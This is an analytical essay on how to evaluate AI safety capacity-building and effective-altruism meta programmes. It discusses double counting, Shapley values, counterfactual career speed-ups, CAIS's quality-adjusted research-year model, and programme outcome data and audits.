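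The best reply to Shah on this point was about economies of scale. He had quoted a figure of £1,667 for the average cost to 80,000 Hours of a significant career change. A commenter answered that the cost in 2016 was more like £300, because the organisation had improved its guide and workshops and was spreading their fixed costs over about a million readers a year. Another workshop produced career changes at about the same cost as the average. Shah accepted that he should have mentioned such economies. Looking back in 2021, he thought that returns to this kind of work were more likely to increase than diminish, though he warned against counting growth that would have happened anyway.

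An organisation that benefits from economies of scale can still have some weak activities. In its review published in September 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had reduced its spending on online advertisements and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact. A donor should therefore ask what an organisation would do with more money, and a job applicant should ask what work it would leave undone if she did not join.

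### Costs that fall on other people

Programmes also tend not to count other people's time. One project that started new student groups estimated that each hour of its staff's time had generated between $187 and $1,270. Shah pointed out that the people who ran each group had probably spent about twenty hours on it. Including their time reduced the range to $167 to $890. He also thought the project had been too optimistic about how many groups would survive. His own estimate was about $200 an hour, which made the work only just worthwhile by this measure.

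Ben Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that student organisers might give up little of value if they would otherwise have spent the time on something like a chess club. Shah strongly disagreed. A commenter who spent about ten hours a week leading a student group said they would otherwise probably have taken another class, worked as a teaching assistant or done technical research.

By 2021 Shah thought this criticism had become stronger. People trying to improve the supply of AI safety researchers often asked him for an hour or two of his time, which he valued highly, and he doubted that they counted it in their costs. This problem is easier to fix than most of the others, because a programme can ask its mentors and speakers to record their hours.

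Todd thought the concerns were reasonable but wanted a detailed case that organisations were making these mistakes. Shah answered that an outsider who sees only an organisation's metrics can't tell whether it is optimising for them. In 2021 he called the lack of evidence for such mistakes the biggest weakness of his own post. He thought most meta charities were doing great work and should get more money, and he had never argued for cutting meta work. He feared that impressive ratios would later lead donors to give these charities too much.

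### Five programmes, one person

In Shah's best-known example, several organisations help the same person. Alice discovers effective altruism through a local group, attends a workshop on reasoning, starts a company because of 80,000 Hours and signs two pledges to donate. Five organisations have each spent $1,000 on her, and she goes on to do $2,000 worth of good. If she would have done none of it had any one of them been missing, each can correctly say that its $1,000 produced $2,000. But together they have spent $5,000 to produce $2,000. Shah made up the numbers and expected real programmes to do better.

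The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the $2,000 without counting any of it twice. The entry *Shapley values*, on the EA Forum, loosely describes it as an average of each contributor's counterfactual impact over all the ways in which the group could have come together. To calculate it, imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, note how much each one adds on arrival, and average the result over every possible order. For contributor *i* the formula is

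*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of contributors, *S* is any group that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v* is what a group would achieve alone. The sum runs over every such *S*. The fraction in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

When Alice needs all five organisations, the first four to arrive add nothing and the last adds $2,000. Each organisation is last in a fifth of the possible orders of arrival, so its Shapley value is $400. If any one of the five is enough, the first to arrive adds $2,000 and the others add nothing. Each organisation is first in a fifth of the orders, so its Shapley value is still $400. But its counterfactual impact is now zero, because Alice would have done just as much good without it.

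| | Alice needs all five | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each organisation | $2,000 | $0 |
| Sum of those impacts | $10,000 | $0 |
| Shapley value of each organisation | $400 | $400 |
| Sum of the Shapley values | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Best decision before anyone has spent money | Fund none | Fund one |

The Shapley values add up correctly, but a donor can't decide what to fund from them alone. If Alice needs all five organisations, helping her costs more than it achieves. If any one is enough, spending $1,000 on one of them achieves $2,000 of good. A donor who saw only that each organisation spends $1,000 to earn $400 of credit would turn them all down in both cases.

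An AI safety researcher may have a similar history. She might have joined a university group, taken a BlueDot course, spoken to 80,000 Hours, trained at MATS and received a grant. Usually only some of these could have replaced each other. Suppose either the university group or the course alone would have introduced her to the field, only MATS could have found her a mentor, and she then does twenty years of research.

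These three programmes can arrive in six orders. MATS makes the career possible in the four orders where it does not arrive first, so its share of the twenty years is 13.3. The university group makes the career possible only in the one order where it arrives after MATS and before the course, so its share is 3.3 years, and the course gets the same. By contrast, the counterfactual impact is twenty years for MATS and zero for each of the others. A funder who closed both introductory programmes because each had zero counterfactual impact would lose the researcher. To avoid this mistake, the funder has to ask what would happen if both closed at once.

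### Whether double counting is a mistake

In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey Savoie (2018) compared the field's claims of impact to a problem at the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Separate teams estimated the deaths from each disease, using their own methods. A staff member found that the estimates for the four biggest killers in one poor country added up to more than all the deaths there. Savoie feared that charities were overstating their combined impact in the same way, since each had its own way of measuring and a reason to report a high figure. He asked organisations to share their data and methods, agree on a common procedure and submit to independent evaluation.

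Giving What We Can's *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations* includes a template that calculates an organisation's counterfactual multiplier in two ways. A common template makes figures easier to compare, but two organisations that use it can still both count the same donor.

A commenter on Savoie's post replied that counting the same result twice isn't necessarily an error. Suppose Darren gives $1 million to good charities because of Giving What We Can, which has persuaded nobody else. The charities would be $1 million worse off without Darren, and also $1 million worse off without Giving What We Can. Both statements are true, but adding the two amounts to get a joint effect of $2 million would be a mistake, because the charities would lose only $1 million in a world without either of them.

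Savoie's comparison with disease fails here because official statistics assign each death to one underlying cause, so the deaths from each cause add up to the total, whereas an event can depend on many people at once. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) gives the example of a drowning person. Amy performs CPR while Bob calls an ambulance. The victim would have died if either had not acted, so each of them saved a life, although only one person was in danger.

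Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, defended this way of counting in 1984, and *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates his view. If two people together save two lives that neither could have saved alone, and each would have acted whatever the other did, each should count two lives. If one of them counted only her half, she would see no difference between staying and leaving to save one other person by herself, although only one person would be saved instead of two if she left.

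But people who all calculate their own impact correctly can still make a bad decision together. Another commenter imagined a person who will give $1,000 to charity if two outreach groups both reach her, but nothing if only one does. Anna and Bob have $600 each, and each can fund one of the groups. If Anna knows that Bob will fund his group, she can turn her $600 into $1,000 for the charity, and Bob can reason the same way about her. Together they spend $1,200 to raise $1,000, so the charity would have received more if both had given to it directly.

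The critic who had defended counterfactual impact fully agreed with this point, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Savoie is right that nobody can judge a whole field by adding up its members' claims, and that someone who funds several programmes should compare their total cost with their total effect. But an organisation can still truthfully count all of a result as its own impact when the result also depended on others, as his critic argues.

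### Should anyone maximise a Shapley value?

In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere proposed that people choose what to do by their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. He imagined twenty people who can either join a project worth 100, which needs all of them, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. If each person expects the others to join, her counterfactual impact is 100 if she joins and 10 if she works alone, so she joins. All twenty then produce a total of 100, when they would have produced 200 by working separately. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so by Sempere's rule she would work alone.

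He also argued that counterfactual impact handles duplicated achievements badly. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so by this measure neither made a difference, yet it seems odd to say that nobody deserves credit. The Shapley value gives each of them half. That seems a sensible way to share the credit, but it would be a poor guide for a third mathematician who knew of their work and was deciding whether to invent calculus again.

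The size of a Shapley value also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state runs a vaccination programme and a small charity spends $100,000 on reminders, which lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, at a cost of $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to an eleventh and the cost rises to $2.20, even though the charity has done the same work. An evaluator of MATS would also have to choose whether to count the programme as one contributor or count its staff, mentors and funders separately.

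Sempere accepts that the calculation is also difficult, because the number of possible groups doubles with each new contributor. Twenty contributors can form more than a million groups, and someone has to estimate what each would have achieved. A sequel, *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020), lists puzzles in which the Shapley value of an action is ambiguous or counterintuitive.

The most useful exchange on this question followed David Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, which had called the Shapley value the indisputably correct approach when people cooperate. A commenter, tobycrisford, described three teams that can each spend 2 units on an independent attempt at something worth 8, with a 50% chance of success. Success by more than one team adds nothing. If *N* teams try, the expected gain is

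8 × [1 − (½)^*N*] − 2*N*

This comes to 2 with one team, 2 with two teams and 1 with three. If each team goes ahead whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three will try, because each gets a third of the total gain of 1. They would do better to agree that one of them should do something else. A team that knew the other two were committed would also decide to do something else based on its counterfactual impact, since its attempt would cost 2 and raise the expected result by only 1.

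Another commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that Shapley values could reward people for work that others had already made unnecessary. He also noted that Shapley values always add up to the total result, so anyone trying to maximise their sum is trying to get the best total result and can do that without calculating them. In his view, people who get bad answers from counterfactual reasoning should predict more carefully what others will do.

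Manheim conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for this job. But he thought telling people to model counterfactuals better amounted to saying "get the correct answer", which doesn't help them find it. He has a point, because funders react to one another. 80,000 Hours describes donors who each wait to see whether someone else will pay, to be sure their own money is needed. Charities then spend longer raising funds, and may ask for more than they need to look short of money.

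Manheim also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion to apply Shapley values only when other people's decisions are still "live". Someone choosing a job in AI safety should ask what will change if she takes it, because other people's plans are mostly settled. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving can influence which programmes exist, so it should compare whole sets of programmes, including sets that leave some out. Shapley values are better suited to dividing a prize, or to checking whether several organisations have claimed the same researcher in their annual reports.

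### Would it have happened anyway?

A commenter on Savoie's post had evaluated policy campaigns at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. The evaluators first asked organisations how much credit they deserved for a change in the law, but the commenter didn't know what answers like 40% meant. Asking when the change would have happened without the organisation worked better. That question is also hard to answer, but it has a definite meaning.

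Recruiters can ask the same question about careers. A programme can claim credit for a researcher's whole career only if it can show that she would otherwise have done nothing useful for AI safety. That is hard to show, because someone keen enough to apply to a fellowship may well have found the field by another route, or taken a different job that also lowers the risk. If that other job would have been 60% as useful, the programme has added only 40% of the value of each year she works, and if she would have taken the same job at the same time anyway, it has added nothing.

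Programmes usually find out what difference they made by asking the people they have helped, but the answers can mislead in either direction. In his reply to Shah, Todd showed how the answers could make a programme look worse than it is. In his example, three people are deciding whether to sign a pledge. 80,000 Hours gives them a workshop, and then Giving What We Can gives them a talk. Each event raises each person's chance of signing by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%.

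| | Chance at first | After the workshop | After the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Bob | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Carla | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The workshop has added 30 percentage points in total and the talk has added 20, which together are worth half a pledge. But Carla says the talk would have persuaded her anyway, so 80,000 Hours counts nothing. Bob says he was about 90% certain before the talk, so Giving What We Can counts a tenth of a pledge. Neither organisation counts its effect on Amy.

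Shah thought the example was unrealistic because its effects were too small. 80,000 Hours counted only people who said they would probably not have signed the pledge without it, and a workshop that adds ten percentage points can't take someone from below 50% to certainty. He thought a more typical student joins a local group, which raises her chance of signing to perhaps 30%, and then signs on the spot at a workshop. 80,000 Hours counts the whole pledge, and the local group probably counts a good part of it too. Shah's version seems closer to how people usually change careers, but neither he nor Todd had the data to settle the question. Surveys of AI safety alumni share this weakness.

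### Counting a career change as a speed-up

80,000 Hours used to count "significant plan changes", which its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) defined as a 20% shift in someone's plans that was plausibly due to the organisation. It had collected 107 of these by December 2013. A person who would have made the same change a year later anyway counted as much as one who would never have made it.

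80,000 Hours had a more cautious method by 2018. A commenter speaking for the organisation on Savoie's post said that it rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. Most often it assumed that the person would have made the same move eventually, and that it had brought the move forward by six months to four years. That is 2% to 13% of a thirty-year research career. With claims this small, several organisations can help the same person without their combined claims exceeding the impact of that person's whole career.

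The speed-up model suits a field that people can discover in many ways. In 2015 a commenter on Wildeford's post predicted that, as more groups promoted effective altruism, each would increasingly affect when people joined, by making them join sooner. AI safety has probably reached that point in some places. A computer science student who misses her university's AI safety club can still hear about the subject from the news, a podcast or a lecturer.

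But the model can hide the most valuable cases. Suppose a programme places someone who will do ten years of research. There is a 50% chance that she would have started at the same time without it, a 30% chance that she would have started two years later, and a 20% chance that she would never have joined. The expected gain is

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.6 research-years

The chance that she would never have joined accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6, although it is the least likely of the three. Nanda, who almost took a job at a trading firm, may have been such a case. A programme that wants to measure its effect should therefore look for people who had a definite plan to do something else, since they add far more to the total than the average delay among everyone else does.

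Hiring someone can also affect other organisations. When 80,000 Hours hired Rob Wiblin, he left his post as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague moved half his time to that role from another project, which then had to look for a new director. Counting only Wiblin's new job would miss the losses to two other organisations. The effects can also be good, since if two good candidates apply for one job, the one who doesn't get it may do something valuable elsewhere. But if safety teams lack the money or managers to expand, an additional applicant may only change whom they hire.

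### A worked multiplier

Suppose three people spend a year running a training programme that places ten researchers, each of whom will work in AI safety for ten years. If we credit the programme with all their work, it will produce 100 research-years, or about 33 for each year of staff time. The corrections discussed so far quickly reduce this figure.

| Correction | Research-years |
|---|---|
| Ten researchers work for ten years each | 100 |
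| Each would have started one year later without the programme | 10 |
| Each is 0.7 times as productive as the staff would have been | 7 |
| Three additional staff achieve a third as much as the average three | 2.3 |
| Result for each of the three staff-years | 0.8 |

On these assumptions, the next three people would do slightly more good by spending the year on research. The correction for timing is the largest, removing 90% of the impact originally claimed, and is also one of the hardest to measure. The programme breaks even if it gets each researcher into the field a little over 15 months sooner. If it speeds them up by between six months and four years, the range 80,000 Hours has used, the multiplier is between 0.4 and 3.1.

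Other changes to the assumptions can also move the answer across the line:

| One change to the assumptions | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One of the ten would never have joined without the programme | 1.5 |
| The recruits are as productive as the staff | 1.1 |
| Additional staff achieve as much as the average | 2.3 |
| Mentors lose half a research-year of their own work | 0.6 |

The corrections may also overlap. An expanded programme might achieve less because its extra recruits are weaker, or because they were the most likely to have joined anyway. In that case, the reduction to a third already includes part of the corrections for quality and timing, and applying all three in full would count some of the same loss twice.

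The calculation is also unfair to the programme because it assumes that the three staff would have added three full years of research by becoming researchers themselves. They might have taken jobs that other people would otherwise have filled. If those people would have done the work 80% as well, the three staff would have added only 0.6 research-years between them. The programme's 2.3 research-years would then give a multiplier of 3.9.

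A commenter on Shah's post observed that research on threats to humanity's survival has the same problems as meta work. Several organisations pursue the same goal through activities of uneven value, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without them. The 0.8 figure is right only if the three staff would have done research that nobody else was about to do.

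## What surveys, programme evaluations and cost models have found

The multiplier of 0.8 rests on made-up inputs. Funders and training programmes have tried to measure the real values, mainly by asking people what changed their careers and by checking where graduates ended up.

### Asking people what influenced them

In 2020 and 2023, the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included staff at AI companies and at the main technical and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. An open-ended question asked for the four most important influences on their career path. Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 60% of the 329 respondents in 2023 named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

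| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

Bergal warns that the sample may not represent the field. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity building, and people who knew that Coefficient Giving was asking may have thought first of the groups it funds. The way respondents were found could by itself change the results a lot. If half of them came through such organisations, and 90% of that half named a funded programme compared with 30% of the rest, the overall share in the sample would be 60%. But if only a fifth of the whole field had those connections, the share across the field would be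 42%.

The answers also mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was just starting, so its 2% doesn't show how influential it is now. Bergal adds that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whereas newcomers today often discover the field directly.

An important influence can still make little difference to where someone ends up. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that one of Coefficient's career grants and a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, were very important to him. He also thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway, but more slowly. He could have listed both the grant and the fellowship in the survey.

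The survey sampled people who had already entered the field or were close to it, so it can't show how many students joined a university group and then went into something else, or what it cost to reach them. A funder can conclude that university groups and 80,000 Hours were part of many respondents' histories, but not that more money for either would produce more researchers.

### A model that counts research-years

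In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, commissioned a set of models to compare programmes by cost. The models measure research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done in the present, by a research scientist at peak productivity whose ability is average for the machine learning community. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable when someone chooses inputs to fool them.

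*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* sets out the calculation. It starts with the number of participants that a budget can support, then estimates how much research each will do over the next sixty years:

QARYs per participant = *w* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *v*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *w* is the weight for the type of job, and *a* is the participant's ability. A research scientist has a weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or doctoral student 0.1. For students, *w* also includes the chance of getting such a job. Inside the integral, *h* is the share of a full working year spent on research at time *t*, *r* is the relevance of the topic, *p* is productivity compared with the person's peak, *v* is the value of research done then compared with research done today, and *q* is the probability that the person still works in AI.

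The model calculates each participant's expected QARYs with and without the programme, then multiplies the difference by the number of participants to get the benefit. In CAIS's simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work on adversarial robustness for the remaining 58 years. Without the programme, they would choose topics irrelevant to safety. Each therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and all ten add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

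CAIS then replaced these simple values with estimates for real programmes. Its undergraduate research stipends produced 560 QARYs per $1 million when it counted only costs and participants. Adding the students' job prospects raised this to 2,600, and adding ability and relevance raised it to 18,000. Finally, allowing for lower productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later research reduced it to 340.

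Three of the programmes took place at major machine learning conferences. One was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition on finding trojans, which are hidden faults planted in a model. The other two were a workshop and a social event at the NeurIPS conference. CAIS compared all its programmes with two hypothetical grants that would pay an unusually able researcher to study trojans.

| Programme or grant | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
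|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| *Grant: one scientist for a year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Grant: one doctoral student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
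| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

If the estimates are taken at face value, the social does about 170 times as much per dollar as funding a scientist, and the Atlas Fellowship does about a thirty-sixth as much. CAIS's own course, MLSS, came second from last, so CAIS didn't simply favour its own work. But it describes the inputs as "first-pass guesses", most of them second-hand and made after brief thought. It had not discussed the Atlas figures with the programme's main organisers, who were too busy.

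### The assumptions behind the spread

Cost per person explains much of the difference. The social cost about $15 for each person who came, and the workshop about $200. Part of the social's advantage over the $500,000 grant is that the grant covers a scientist's work for a year, whereas the people at the social already had jobs, and the model doesn't count their pay as a cost of the event. The social has the best ratio, but the workshop produces more than twice as many QARYs in total, and a million dollars would not buy 190 equally useful socials.

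The benefits of the cheap events depend on very small changes in what people study. CAIS assumed that half of the research by scientists, professors and doctoral students in the Trojan Detection Challenge was already on trojans, which it rated ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It rated the other half 0.1, so the average relevance was 5.05. CAIS assumed that the contest would shift 2% of these people's later research towards trojans, raising the average to 5.15. Almost all the contest's lasting benefit comes from that rise of 0.1, so halving the 2% would halve the benefit. CAIS got such figures by asking practitioners, and admits that this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number. It recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of similar researchers.

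A reader who ran the code questioned the estimate for the social. It credits the event with 150 QARYs, or about half a QARY for each of a little over 300 attendees, which the reader found surprising for a social event. CAIS had counted roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The estimate is more plausible than it sounds, because a professor working on trojans earns credit for both her job and her topic and would produce half a QARY in about ten hours. It is quite possible that a good conversation redirects ten hours of a professor's work over the rest of her career, but nobody checked whether this happened.

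Readers also questioned the ability figures. The scientist in the hypothetical grant has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 QARYs for the year. Small adjustments for time and productivity reduce this to 84. One reader asked where the ability figures came from. Another looked for the factor of ten in the published code and found every ability setting equal to one. CAIS had confirmed in an earlier reply that the result included the tenfold ability, but nobody in the thread answered the question about the code.

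This factor determines whether the student group is better than funding a researcher directly. If the scientist has ten times average ability, the grant produces 170 QARYs per $1 million and the student group 140. With an average scientist, the grant would produce only 17, and the student group would do about eight times better. CAIS doubts that anyone can predict very large differences in ability before a person has a publication record. A funder choosing between an established scientist and a group of undergraduates has such a record for the scientist, so a factor above one seems reasonable, though nothing in the model shows that it should be ten.

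The rate at which research loses value with delay affects the totals more than the ranking. CAIS treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, mainly because early work can shape a young field. This and the other adjustments in the last step cut the estimates for professional programmes by a factor of about 14 and those for student programmes by a factor of 20 to 70. The exception is the student group, which ranks first among the student programmes if later research loses value very quickly and joint last if it loses value very slowly, because some of its members are already doctoral students and will start sooner.

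### From research-years to lower risk

A QARY measures research effort, and the relevance rating links that effort to safety. CAIS's staff decide that one topic is worth ten times another, and switching between two plausible sets of ratings could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of a thousand. The model therefore can't show whether the added research lowered the risk from AI. CAIS chose not to estimate that directly because it would have required strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes.

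Better data on careers would not remove this difficulty. Kidd points out that nobody can observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term, and that substitute measures may mislead. People in the field still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has made AI safer or more dangerous, so someone who trained ten researchers in that method could know that all ten had careers in it without knowing whether their work had made AI safer.

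The unit also gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a course that led a student to write a good AI law would score zero.

CAIS left tools out too, and nobody has published a comparison between a tool and a training programme in a common unit. The tool in the earlier example allows a rough one. It added 25 research-years over a rival in five years and took seven engineer-years, which would cost $1.4 million at $200,000 a year per engineer. If its users have average ability and work on topics as relevant as trojans, the tool produces about 180 QARYs per $1 million before any discount for time, close to the grant for a scientist. If their topics are only as relevant as adversarial robustness, it produces 18. A real comparison would require data on who uses a tool and what they study.

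### What training programmes report

Most programmes measure their success by how many graduates work in AI safety, but that number can be far from the programme's effect. When BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course began, 18 participants were working on AI safety. By the time of BlueDot's analysis, 123 graduates were, about 37% of the cohort. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that only 20 of the 105 newcomers would not be in the field without the course, based on their answers to a 2024 survey and the career plans they had given in 2022. BlueDot says the course helped the other 85 find useful work sooner.

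According to *2022 AI alignment course*, BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants and spent £440 per student. That comes to about £1,400 for each newcomer to the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20 who would otherwise have stayed out. Even £7,500 is a low cost for a whole career. But that figure depends on people's guesses about what they would have done without the course, and the field was growing quickly during those two years anyway. BlueDot hasn't published what happened to the 108 applicants it turned down.

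BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It also claims more than 10,000 alumni, so 25% would be more than 2,500 people. That is well above the nearly 1,000 full-time jobs that 80,000 Hours reports for everyone BlueDot has reached. Perhaps BlueDot counts roles outside AI safety, or perhaps the 25% applies to only some of the alumni, but neither is clear from the slogan.

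MATS has more detailed data from a survey of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 replies, 106 of which it could match to the cohorts in its analysis. Among respondents from the most recent cohort, 33% had published something since the programme, compared with 75% and 83% in two earlier cohorts. The newest alumni had had less time to publish, so the drop doesn't mean that the programme was getting worse. MATS acknowledges that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

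The figures on employers are harder to use. For the most recent cohort, the MATS table lists 94% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. These can't be separate groups, and the written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations than the table does. Those columns aren't reliable enough to use until MATS explains how it sorted the employers.

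The answers about how MATS helped are more informative. Thirty-two respondents named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Greater skill improves a person's research, but a stronger CV may only help them get a job that another good candidate would have taken. It can also help the employer find them faster.

In the earlier *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of respondents said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In the same survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that is easy to misread because it combines two very different answers. About 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were determined enough to enter the field by another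 route.

Adding one person to a MATS cohort could be good value even if it only brings them into research a year sooner. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* estimates that $100,000 is four to five times the cost of a place, which implies $20,000 to $25,000 for that extra year of research. The full cost is a good deal higher, because it also includes the researcher's salary for the year and the time of a mentor whom MATS doesn't pay.

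ARENA, the course that teaches with TransformerLens, publishes results soon after each run. Its London course in May and June 2026 received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. Their average rating of their own skill, out of 10, rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing language models. On average, they estimated that learning the five-week course's material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. If they were right, the course saved an average of 4.6 weeks per person, or about 2.3 years in total. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, which this calculation doesn't include.

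Six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months, but ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before the course began, so these jobs are not evidence of the course's effect. Two other participants were in hiring processes that resulted directly from their time at ARENA, which is better evidence, though neither had a job yet. ARENA collected these answers on the last day, when people are likely to feel most positive and nobody has had time to use the skills. After the previous course, held in January and February, ARENA counted 24 participants who were applying for full-time technical safety jobs or planned to, which is a record of intentions.

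Kairos, which runs the research mentoring programme SPAR and supports university groups, counted its past participants in full-time AI safety jobs without relying on a survey. It had an AI agent search for them, then checked each case by hand, and found around 80. Kairos says a large fraction of these careers are mainly due to its work, partly because many of the people had dealt only with Kairos. That is a reasonable clue, but without Kairos they might have found another programme. Kairos doesn't say how many participants it searched for, so readers can't calculate what share of them hold such jobs. SPAR alone expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round.

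GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* gives examples of where its alumni went, including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI, but these examples don't show where most alumni go.

### An audit of seventeen programmes

These weaknesses are common across the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and Kairos, had published. Thomas-Walters specialises in evaluation and has no connection with any of them. She used AI for the first search, then checked every figure against the original page.

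| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before the programme ran | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

Some of the most striking figures appeared only in promotional material. LASR Labs claimed in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone into AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70% in an appeal for donations.

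AI Safety Camp, which has a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessor, Arb Research, warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those whose involvement seems to jump afterwards "may not have needed" the camp to start doing research. The camp also published the estimate least flattering to it, which makes the assessment more credible than most, but Arb had no comparison group either.

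Thomas-Walters thought that better-funded programmes were generally less rigorous. Kidd believes instead that AI Safety Camp paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise money, whereas richer programmes had less reason to. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. If so, the funder may know more than the public evidence shows, but nobody else can check its reasoning or learn from it.

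ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included the response rate, an estimate for people who hadn't replied and the full cost of each outcome. ML4Good aims to follow a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

No AI safety programme in the audit has compared the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Many score their applicants and keep the records, so they could make this comparison for past cohorts without changing their admissions process.

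Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design. An evaluator takes the old application scores and finds out who was working full time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. Public profiles and publications would supply much of this, so the evaluator wouldn't need a survey. She then estimates how the outcome changes with the score on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the two lines where they meet it:

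effect at the cutoff = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it

If 80% of people just above the line are working in AI safety, compared with 60% of those just below it, the programme has raised the figure by 20 percentage points. That is a quarter of the 80% it would normally advertise as its placement rate. In a simple comparison with 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the effect would be clear. With 30 in each group, the margin is about 23 points, and the evaluator could not rule out that the programme had no effect. A course the size of ARENA would therefore have to combine several cohorts or share data with other programmes.

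About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, about 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers. Each mentor or research group ranked its own applicants, so the final stage had no single cutoff. An evaluator could compare the last person each group accepted with the first on its waiting list. Comparing applicants on either side of the earlier cutoff, which about 600 people passed, would be much less useful, because those just above it had little chance of an offer.

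The comparison is fair only if people close to the line are about equally promising. Some evidence suggests that selectors can't separate them well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three cohorts. But these figures cover only people MATS had accepted. A commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* points out that if a programme admits only those with the highest scores, their scores differ little, and even a good test will seem to predict poorly. The scores may still separate strong applicants from weak ones across the whole pool, but that doesn't make a comparison near the line unfair.

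A more serious objection is that the best participants may account for most of a programme's value. A commenter who works with ML4Good said that in a group of fifteen, the top three often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates would miss that impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without help, so the programme may change less for them. Her reply works well for job placement but not for all of a programme's other effects. Hobbhahn would very probably have worked on AI safety without MATS, so a study of employment would show no effect on him. But if he is right that Apollo would not exist without MATS, the study would have missed the programme's largest result.

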